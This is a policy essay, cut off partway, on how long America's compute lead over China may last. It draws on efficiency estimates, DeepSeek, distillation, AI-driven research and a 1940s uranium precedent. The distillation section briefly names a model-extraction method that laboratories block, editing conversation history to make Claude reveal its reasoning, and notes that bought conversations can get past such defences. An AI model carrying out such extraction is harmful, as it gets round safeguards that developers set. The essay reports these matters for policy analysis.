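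Developers were adding compute while they improved their methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to separate them using Meta's Llama models. Meta trained several sizes of each Llama generation with the same methods and data, so the differences within a generation show the effect of compute alone. On a scale that combines many tests, ten times the compute raised a model's score by about 0.39. The best models' scores were also rising by about 0.3 a year for reasons other than compute. To get that 0.3 from compute alone, a developer would have needed about six times as much, so efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. But the estimate is fourfold using only Llama 2 and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1.

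Another method is to track the least compute that any model has used to reach a given level of performance. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Californian research institute MIRI, fits a line through the record-setting models at each level and estimates that efficiency improves about 60-fold a year. Lines through so few models can be very misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models would imply that efficiency improves more than 200-million-fold a year.

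Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote the February 2026 Epoch AI article, now guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Controlled experiments give much lower figures. Patel and Han found 1.57-fold a year, and Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found about 1.6-fold with the data and model size fixed.

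The experiments use tiny models and leave out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Post-training matters a lot. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models that predicted text equally well before post-training, scores on other tests still rose about half as fast as they did for the best open-weight reasoning models overall. Tenfold is therefore a reasonable but poorly supported central guess for overall progress.

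### How long a compute lead lasts

Suppose efficiency improves by a factor *a* each year and every improvement spreads freely. A follower with 1/R of the leader's compute needs R times today's efficiency to reach the leader's present level. It gets there after t years, when aᵗ = R, which gives

t = ln R / ln a

The table uses a sixfold gap, slightly below the sevenfold American lead by location, and a gap twice as large.

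| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Wait if R = 6 | Wait if R = 12 | Time gained by doubling the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Small controlled experiments | 46 months | 63 months | 18 months |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 20 months | 27 months | 8 months |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 12 months | 17 months | 5 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 9 months | 13 months | 4 months |
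| 60 | MIRI | 5 months | 7 months | 2 months |

A government that doubled the compute gap would add about eight months to its lead at the older rate of threefold a year, but less than four at tenfold. At the tenfold rate, a sixfold gap gives a lead of nine months. That is within Wang's estimate of the American laboratories' lead, but the rate is so uncertain that the match may be a coincidence.

The follower's own compute also grows. If it grows by a factor of *s* each year, the wait falls to ln R / (ln a + ln s). Huawei's 2026 output alone would add about 40% to China's stock of compute. At that growth rate, the wait for a sixfold gap falls from 20 months to 15 if efficiency improves threefold a year, but only from nine months to eight if it improves tenfold.

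New methods don't always spread freely. Pilz, Heim and Brown note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. If the leader keeps each improvement secret for six months, the follower waits six months longer. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, that delay helps the leader as much as making its compute lead 3.2 times as large.

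Secrecy may matter more now, because the leading laboratories seem to be improving faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the prediction errors of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain calculate that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The error alone doesn't show how much of this came from new methods rather than more compute.

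### The leader gets the same gains

The formula gives the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. By then the leader will have advanced too, by using the same new methods on more chips. Suppose the leader has 600 units of compute and the follower 100, and efficiency improves tenfold a year. After about nine months the follower has 600 units of effective compute, but the leader has 3,600. If the leader keeps six times as many chips, the follower will always be about nine months behind.

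Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that developers get better performance for a given budget, so the biggest spenders improve too. A new capability therefore tends to appear first at the developer with the most compute, then at companies with moderate budgets, and eventually among individuals.

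By this reasoning, the free spread of methods limits how long the leader can be the only one with a particular capability, without shrinking the lead itself. An export control might keep China nine months behind indefinitely, but it could keep a capability the United States has today out of Chinese hands for only nine months.

Which of these matters more depends on the use. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks can only improve so far. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better model is of little use and followers can catch up completely. In direct contests such as high-speed trading, a small advantage can win most of the reward. A nine-month lead in military AI could therefore be very valuable if its uses resemble trading, but would soon be of little value if they resemble reading digits.

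American laboratories benefit from efficiency too. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and often much less. GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ in 2023.

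About 29,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days if they ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, which is enough for its developers to attempt a run of that size. They would still need to know Anthropic's methods or do enough experiments to find their own. A commenter in the forum thread backslashN's Shortform (2026) adds that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could have used more.

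### Methods that work better at large scale

The catch-up formula also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The benefit of switching to the Transformer therefore grows with the size of the training run.

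Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to the larger training runs of 2023 and estimated a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain is due to switching from LSTMs to Transformers and correcting how developers divide compute between model size and training data. The other improvements helped about equally at every scale, but those the team tested gave less than a tenfold gain combined.

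They conclude that developers with a lot of compute have gained more from new methods than smaller ones have. They estimate that the total gain rises from about 20-fold for a training run of 10¹⁶ operations to 3,360-fold for one of about 10²². If it rises steadily in between, a developer with a sixth of the leader's compute still gets about half the leader's gain, so the handicap for a country like China is probably moderate. A developer whose compute stops growing has a bigger problem, because it has already switched to Transformers and would make no further progress until somebody invented something new.

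These results depend on extrapolating to runs more than 10,000 times as large as the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because their employers kept adding compute. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for and find other methods.

Looking for new methods takes compute as well. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small tests but fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that ideas can also look bad in small tests but work at large scale, so a laboratory that can run only small tests may discard a method that would have worked. A shortage of compute therefore probably slows invention more than imitation. A Chinese developer can copy a published method after a few trial runs, but if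 American laboratories keep their results secret, it has to do the search itself.

### DeepSeek and its successors

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to the model's technical report, training took 2.8 million H800 GPU hours, or about eight weeks on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that would cost $5.6 million.

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, used all 405 billion of its weights for each of 15.6 trillion tokens, which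 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. V3 used less than a tenth of that compute and did better on many tests.

DeepSeek's engineers also adapted to the H800's slow links. They limited how many servers each token's data had to visit, set aside part of each chip to manage the traffic, and did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision. The savings were real, but the comparison with Llama exaggerates them because Meta had chosen a simpler design that was not the most efficient available.

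The $5.6 million covered only the final training run. DeepSeek's report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited press reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. If those reports were right, the cluster that trained V3 made up about 4% of DeepSeek's chips.

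Investors at first took the low cost to mean that developers would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day. Critics of the export controls concluded that the controls had failed, or had even forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, argued that V3 was roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes his guess that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. He thought the controls had become more important, because American companies would apply the same savings to far more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

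Amodei's explanation fits the evidence better. The access effect predicts that a follower will match an older model at a fraction of its cost, and V3 did so. That result doesn't show that DeepSeek could have kept up with a leader that used equally good methods and several times as many chips, but it is evidence against the idea that chip controls can keep a known capability out of China for long.

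In November 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would reduce the size of the model by a factor of about three to four, though not necessarily the compute used to build it. Z.ai evidently still wanted a larger model, since it had also planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion weights, that month but fell behind schedule.

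### Distillation

Distillation, in which a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger one's answers, saves compute by using work another developer has already done. DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1, using about 800,000 examples to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the model it imitated, with 3% of that model's training compute.

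Distillation is especially useful for reasoning. A model that learns to solve hard problems by trial and error may spend compute on many failed attempts for each success. A student model trained on the teacher's successful solutions avoids most of that compute. But distillation mainly helps a follower reach the teacher's level, not pass it. Published figures for the student's training compute also usually omit the compute used to develop the teacher, which makes the student look more efficient than it is.

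Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that wider use of distillation in China could make the American chip controls less effective. Not every Chinese company relies on distillation. Stan's *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (2026) reports that ByteDance's founder told its researchers not to distil rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. This was easier for ByteDance than for most companies, since it rents a lot of compute abroad.

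In September 2026 several US agencies issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. China's commerce ministry replied that the technique was neutral and that American companies used it too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). By mid-October the US government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over the allegations.

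The American laboratories did more to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to make Claude reveal its reasoning. OpenAI also tightened its defences. Chinese developers then turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. This suggests that the defences worked, but that they are of limited use unless every leading laboratory adopts them. Controls on chipmaking equipment have the same problem, because the United States needs several allies to impose them too.

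A model's answers are also harder to withhold than chips. Laboratories earn their money by giving answers to hundreds of millions of people, any of whom can copy them. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that laboratories may be able to stop direct extraction fairly easily, but will find it harder to stop developers from buying other people's conversations with the models.

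Even partial blocking can cause delay. If it cut a follower's yearly efficiency gain from tenfold to sixfold, closing a sixfold gap would take twelve months instead of nine. One person familiar with Z.ai's plans told reporters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5, and that the November rule on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) adds that DeepSeek's next flagship model has stalled too. The Business Times reports that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely, so its planners evidently don't expect better methods to make up for the lost chips.

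## How large the compute gap may become, and what it buys

The US government can restrict smuggling and rentals, but it has less influence over Chinese chip factories and very little over the spread of better methods. In two scenarios from December 2026, Rhodium Group estimated how much American policy and Chinese production could change the compute gap by 2030. In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the largest American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the government enforces its rules on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

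| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Each figure is the compute installed in the United States, whoever uses it, divided by the compute available to Chinese companies, wherever it is located. American companies' chips abroad therefore don't count toward the American total, and a chip in Virginia that a Chinese company rents could count on both sides. In the earlier worked example, this method would give 14 million divided by 2.2 million, or about 6.4, compared with 7 when both sides are counted by user.

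Enforcement matters most in 2027, because Chinese factories can't expand much by then. If the American stock is the same in both scenarios, a 12-fold gap instead of a 7-fold one means that Chinese companies have about 40% less compute. A reduction that large is plausible, because central estimates for the end of 2025 suggest that smuggled and rented chips made up about 1.3 million of the 2.7 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies could use.

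By 2030 Chinese production matters too. If the American stock is 100 units, Chinese companies have 20 in the transactional scenario, or 33 if Chinese production is strong. In the strict scenario they have about 6, or 20 with strong production. Strong Chinese production adds about 14 units under either policy, and a looser American policy also adds about 14. Rhodium Group calls Chinese production the dominant variable late in the strict scenario, but in its own figures American policy matters about as much. This is hard to see in the ratios because adding the same amount to a smaller stock changes the ratio more. The first 14 units cut the American lead from 17 times the Chinese stock to 5 times, and the next 14 cut it to 3 times.

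Most of the chips running in 2030 will probably be less than three years old, so strong production would require China to make about a fifth as much compute in those years as the United States installs. That would be a big change, since Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The weak case therefore looks safer until about 2028, but there is little evidence about 2030. Rhodium Group thinks American policy will most likely fall between the two scenarios.

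Some published estimates of the gap are much larger because they count only the compute each country adds in a year. IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, but less than 4 times as much if Nvidia could sell the B30A there. In IFP's most permissive scenario, China would obtain slightly more than the United States. Differences in new compute would soon affect the total stock too, because it has been doubling about every seven months.

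### Experiments, users and AI workers

Lennart Heim, writing for RAND in 2025, compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with only a few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it will struggle to make a wide range or to sell in large numbers. Similarly, a country short of chips can put enough of them into one model to match its rival, but the shortage limits how many experiments its laboratories can run, how many laboratories can compete and how many people can use the results.

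By late 2026 Chinese models were fairly close to American ones. Wang, in Freedom Frequency, estimated the lag at six to nine months, Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* put it at several months or more, and in August Rhodium Group had judged the two sides to be at parity.

Heim compares AI systems to virtual employees. With about ten times China's compute, the United States could employ about ten times as many of them, in drug discovery, logistics and AI research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses a ratio of 9 to 1 and points out that if the United States only matched the compute China uses for research, it would have an even larger advantage in everything else. If China uses half of its 1 unit of compute for research and one American laboratory does the same, the United States has 8.5 of its 9 units left and China has 0.5, a ratio of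 17. If four competing American laboratories each use half a unit, the ratio is still 14.

The advantage in research is smaller, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart but does research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. By the same rule, a ninefold lead would make research three times as fast, but only if American laboratories shared their chips and results, which they don't.

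Heim's argument fits DeepSeek's trouble serving users of its R1 model. But ten times as many virtual employees will produce ten times as much value only if companies can find enough useful work for them.

### Enough compute for one laboratory

A government may worry less about how many AI workers a rival country has than about one very capable model. In that case, Barath Harithas argues in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, national chip totals are the wrong measure. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) China would only need enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans, much as a country can deter a nuclear attack with fewer warheads than its enemy.

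Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million, counting chips of all speeds. The largest American training runs of the time used about 100,000 accelerators. Harithas judged that China could probably already match runs of that size, and might later match clusters of 300,000 to a million.

Since 2022, the Chinese government has tried to pool the country's compute through a national network, though chips in different cities are harder to use for one training run. Pooling would also leave China with fewer teams trying different ideas, because chips that go to a chosen laboratory aren't available to the others.

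Harithas also expects leading laboratories to need more and more compute. GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and a leading model in 2030 might take millions. He thinks a patchwork of smuggled, downgraded and Chinese chips would no longer be enough at that scale. For example, suppose China can concentrate five times as much compute as the largest training run needs. If the need grows fivefold each year and China's supply only doubles, the surplus disappears in about 21 months.

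The largest data centres have grown about as fast as this argument requires. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much compute as Colossus 2 had in March 2026. By November, DeepSeek would have needed roughly four times as many chips to match Colossus 2, far more than Huawei has at Horinger.

But a laboratory may not need a site that large to train a strong model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took far less compute than such a site could supply, so a follower that can copy good methods may need only a much smaller cluster. Harithas's threshold applies best to such a follower, while Heim's total matters more to one that has to make its own discoveries.

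### The durable lead assumption

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri opposes the idea that countries should drop safety rules to win an AI race. Abiri argues that it rests on a "durable lead assumption", the belief that a burst of speed can create a gap that rivals can't quickly close.

Abiri's main evidence is how fast Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The United States had about ten times as much compute and nearly twelve times as much private investment in AI during this period. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who take what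 they know to new employers.

The test scores overstate the convergence. By 2024 the best models were close to the highest realistic score on MMLU, so two models could score almost the same and still differ considerably on harder work. The lag in months is a better measure, and by most estimates a lag remained in late 2026. But Abiri is right that a large lead in compute had not produced a lead of several years in models.

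Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, attributes the convergence to gaps in American policy. It credits the talent of Chinese researchers, but argues that their laboratories stay close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks the United States might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped these practices. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would benefit from the policies it recommends.

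Anthropic's figure looks possible under the catch-up formula. A twelvefold gap, as in Rhodium Group's strict scenario for 2027, gives a lead of 12 months if efficiency improves twelvefold a year, or 24 months if it improves 3.5-fold. Most of the rates in that range are within the published estimates. A threefold gap, as in the transactional scenario for 2030, gives less than six months if efficiency improves tenfold a year.

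The November 2026 rule on rented chips will partly test the two explanations. Chinese models should stay about as close as they are now if Abiri is right, but fall further behind over the next year or two if Anthropic is right. The delays that Z.ai and Moonshot expect are weak evidence for Anthropic's explanation, but it is too early to know whether they will last.

### Being first or spreading the technology

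Even a lasting lead in models may matter less than how widely a country uses them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* makes this argument about earlier technologies. Before the First World War, Germany led in much of chemistry, but the United States had more engineers who could put new machine tools to use across many industries, and its economy pulled ahead. The Internet Governance Project uses Ding's argument to oppose the chip controls. It thinks American leadership depends more on selling chips and finding uses for AI than on keeping China a few months behind.

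Heim's point about virtual employees is a good reply to Ding's argument, because spreading AI through an economy takes a lot of compute. A country that adopted machine tools could soon learn to build more of them, but China can't yet make advanced AI chips in large numbers. If millions of Chinese companies wanted AI workers, they would compete for the same limited stock of chips. Ding's argument therefore gives the United States less reason to care about being first with any one model, but no less reason to care about total compute.

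Widespread use of AI requires more than compute. Companies have to reorganise their work, and many tasks need only a small, cheap model. Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important part of the competition, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. The Chinese government is pursuing faster adoption through a programme called AI+. In August 2026 Rhodium Group judged China dominant in connected devices, and the United States and its partners dominant in cloud infrastructure and digital applications. On that evidence it is hard to say which side would spread AI faster if both had enough chips.

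### AI that speeds up AI research

Abiri and Ding both give reasons to doubt that a few months' lead is worth much. Those reasons would be weaker if AI systems could take over AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic adds that this would depend on having enough compute and isn't inevitable.

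A laboratory with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, and so find better methods. Those methods make the next generation of AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run. Anthropic argues in its paper *2028* that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage" in this way. A rival that later obtained as many chips would still be behind in methods.

This growth in the lead depends on AI researchers improving faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose a leader takes six months to double its efficiency with its current chips, and a follower takes 1.9 times as long, which is Parrack's estimate for a Chinese laboratory. The table shows the gap in efficiency after two years, which comes on top of any gap in chips. In the last column, the follower can copy each of the leader's methods six months later.

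| Time needed for each new doubling | Leader's gain | Follower's gain on its own | Gap without copying | Gap with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% longer than the last | 9 times | 4 times | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| The same | 16 times | 4 times | 3.7 | 2 |
| 20% shorter than the last | 150 times | 5 times | 27 | 9 |

These are illustrations, but they show that the argument depends on each doubling taking less time than the last. In that case, a six-month lead can mean a ninefold difference in efficiency despite the copying. If doublings take longer and longer, even a leader that keeps everything secret gains only a moderate advantage.

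The argument also depends on good security. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or copy its secrets overnight. China would still have to run the stolen model on its smaller stock of chips, so the United States could run perhaps nine times as many copies. But the United States would lose its lead in methods and have to rebuild it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) describes how the company tracks the share of its research that AI does. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the details. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its July records and had one copy of Claude study how staff carried them out. Another copy then rated how much of the work AI did. Claude was said to lead when it did most of a task from a general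 instruction while a person supervised. It led about 26% of the work in August, compared with less than 1% in February, and did none of the work fully autonomously.

The increase is very rapid, but the speed-up also depends on how long the rest of the work takes. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude did 90% instantly, the research would be ten times as fast. Most of the benefit therefore comes near the end, when people no longer hold up the remaining tasks. The actual speed-up in August probably differed from 1.35, since Claude also helped with most of the tasks it didn't lead, and its own work took time. The ratings could also be wrong, because a copy of Claude made them.

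Anthropic also reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but this is an even weaker measure of research progress because much of the extra code may matter little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes the stronger claim that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's prediction errors is consistent with this, though more compute could explain part of it. None of this evidence shows that doubling times at a fixed level of compute keep getting shorter, as a runaway lead would require, but it makes that possibility harder to dismiss than it was a year earlier.

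A country with a lead in methods would still have to turn it into a real-world advantage. The Internet Governance Project points to the American war with Iran, in which the United States had better chips, planes and intelligence but failed to bring down Iran's government. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that to gain lasting control, an American government project would have to stay ahead, turn better AI into a decisive advantage, avoid a war and keep control of its own systems. They think some of these tasks are so difficult that trying would be unacceptably dangerous.

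The leader could also use some of its lead to work on safety. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is delaying an early stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. A single six-week delay across a whole country would use up between a sixth and a quarter of a lead of six to nine months. If research were accelerating, the same delay would mean giving up much more capability, but the safety work might also be more valuable.

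How much the compute gap matters for self-improvement depends on when self-improvement begins. If AI takes over most research in 2027 or 2028, Chinese factories will have had little time to expand, and strict enforcement could make a large difference. If that happens after 2030 and Chinese production has grown strongly, the gap would be 5 under strict enforcement and 3 without it, based on Rhodium Group's figures.

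## What the belief does to the chances of an agreement

Both governments could gain from an agreement to slow AI development. Each would be less likely to lose control of its own systems and would spend less on keeping up with the other. But an agreement would also affect the balance of power between them, so each will compare the balance under an agreement with the one it expects otherwise. The terms each side would accept therefore depend on how long it thinks the American lead will last.

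### Why each side may prefer to wait

Suppose the two governments consider freezing the ratio of American to Chinese compute at 7 to 1. An American official who expects the ratio to reach 17 to 1 by 2030, as in Rhodium Group's strict scenario with weak Chinese production, would be giving up a large improvement. A Chinese official who expects fast growth in Chinese production to bring the ratio down to between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 would also be giving up an improvement. Both would refuse the freeze, although their forecasts for 2030 can't both be right.

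If the United States and China both expected a ratio of about 7, neither would lose anything from the freeze, and both would avoid the expense and danger of racing. If both expected 17, China would gain from the freeze and the United States would want something in return. The disagreement blocking the deal is about the future, so better counts of today's chips would only partly resolve it.

Anthropic describes the task for the United States and its allies as largely to avoid squandering their advantage, which leaves little room for trading it away. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. That seems right, since a government that told its companies to avoid Nvidia's chips to reduce its dependence on American suppliers is unlikely to sign a treaty that makes its inferiority permanent,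 even if its own forecasters expect the gap to grow.

### Promises that neither side can make binding

A bargain can also fail when both sides agree about the future. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell asks why states fight when fighting destroys part of what they want and some peaceful division would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later.

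Suppose two states share 100 units of benefits every year. If they fought today, the stronger one would have a 70% chance of taking all the benefits from then on, but the fighting would permanently destroy 10% of them. Fighting is therefore worth 0.7 × 90 = 63 units a year to the stronger state and 0.3 × 90 = 27 to the weaker one. Both would do better with a permanent division of 65 and 35.

Now suppose the weaker state will catch up next year, giving each side an even chance of winning. The weaker state could then get 45 units by fighting, so it won't settle for 35, whatever it promised before. The stronger state can then expect to keep at most 55, less than the 63 it would get by fighting today, so it attacks today even though neither side has misjudged the other.

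Let c be the share that fighting destroys and s the rise in the weaker state's chance of winning. If the states care almost as much about later years as about the present one, the stronger state prefers to fight when

s(1 − c) > c

When c is 10%, a shift of more than 11 percentage points is enough. When c is 25%, the shift must exceed 33 points, and when c is 50%, no shift is large enough. Speed also matters, because the weaker state can only hand over what exists at the time. If it catches up in one year instead of twenty, it has only one year in which to make generous transfers.

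A war between the United States and China would destroy so much that the formula gives little reason to expect one over chips. But Powell applies the same reasoning to other damaging ways of securing a share before power shifts, including coups. By extension, a government whose lead is shrinking might use it to build more powerful AI as fast as possible, at the expense of trade and with a higher risk of accidents. If an official thinks this harm would be small, expecting even a small shift in power is enough to make them prefer racing.

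The United States could instead trade its lead for an agreement while the lead still has value. Chips are hard to trade this way because they are also a source of future bargaining power, like the Golan Heights in one of Powell's examples. If the United States delivered a million chips in return for a Chinese promise to limit training runs, China would have more compute by the time it had to keep the promise. Delivering a tenth of the chips each year, for as long as China complied, would put only a tenth at risk at a time. But the threat to stop deliveries weakens as China's own chips improve, so China will concede less as the lead shrinks.

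If AI instead speeds up its own development and the American lead grows, China becomes the state that does better by acting early. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before an American advantage became durable. To prevent this, the United States would have to promise not to exploit an advantage it didn't yet have, and it has no obvious way to make that promise binding.

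### The uranium monopoly

The closest precedent is the attempt by the United States and Britain to buy up the world's uranium. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to do this, with Major General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, as chairman. That September the Belgian government agreed to sell about 1,700 tons of uranium oxide from the Congo, which had the richest mine then known, and gave the two countries first claim on later output. In December 1945 Groves reported that the Trust controlled 97% of the world's uranium output.

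Groves expected this to prolong the American monopoly on the bomb. In May 1945 he told the officials advising President Truman that the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build one. He based this partly on the ore and partly on a low opinion of Soviet industry. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled Truman's adviser James Byrnes telling him that month that Groves had said Russia had no uranium. Szilard answered that so large a country might lack rich deposits but probably had poor ones.

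Others expected a much shorter monopoly. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, estimated in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. The president of Du Pont, which built the American plutonium plant, thought the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a similar one. In October 1946, American intelligence analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953.

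Meanwhile, the United States was proposing international control of atomic energy. In March 1946 a panel that included Robert Oppenheimer recommended an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run its most dangerous nuclear plants. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. It added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto, and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons first. In December a UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council kept it from taking effect.

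Groves advised Baruch, and a negotiator who shared his expectation that the monopoly would last until 1965 could see little risk in insisting on strict terms and waiting for the Soviet Union to accept them. Bush and Conant's estimate left only until about 1949. Even a better forecast might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), doubts that a different American approach would have stopped him. The plan also asked the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspection while the United States still had the only bombs, and a country that is behind tends to refuse that kind of freeze.

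The Soviet Union got its uranium from several places. In April 1945 an Allied team removed about 1,100 tons of ore from Stassfurt, in the future Soviet zone of Germany, but Soviet scientists found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide elsewhere in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, who led their work, thought this find saved them about a year. The Soviet government then took ore from Czechoslovakia under a secret agreement, reopened old mining districts in Saxony and mined low-grade deposits in Central Asia. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb.

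The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the United States did. Eight weeks earlier, American intelligence analysts had considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

Groves had counted rich ore at working mines and overlooked what a government could do with poor ore if it didn't care about the cost. SemiAnalysis made a similar mistake when it dismissed slower memory and so predicted that Huawei's chip production would fall. But chips differ from uranium in ways that favour the leader. The first Soviet production reactor held about 150 tons of uranium, less than a tenth of the first Belgian contract. Once the Soviet Union had that much, the rest of the Western stockpile couldn't stop it from making a bomb. A country competing in AI needs more compute every year, and its old chips lose value. Many countries also have uranium in the ground, but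 a country that can't buy EUV machines has to invent its own.

### Cold War controls on computers

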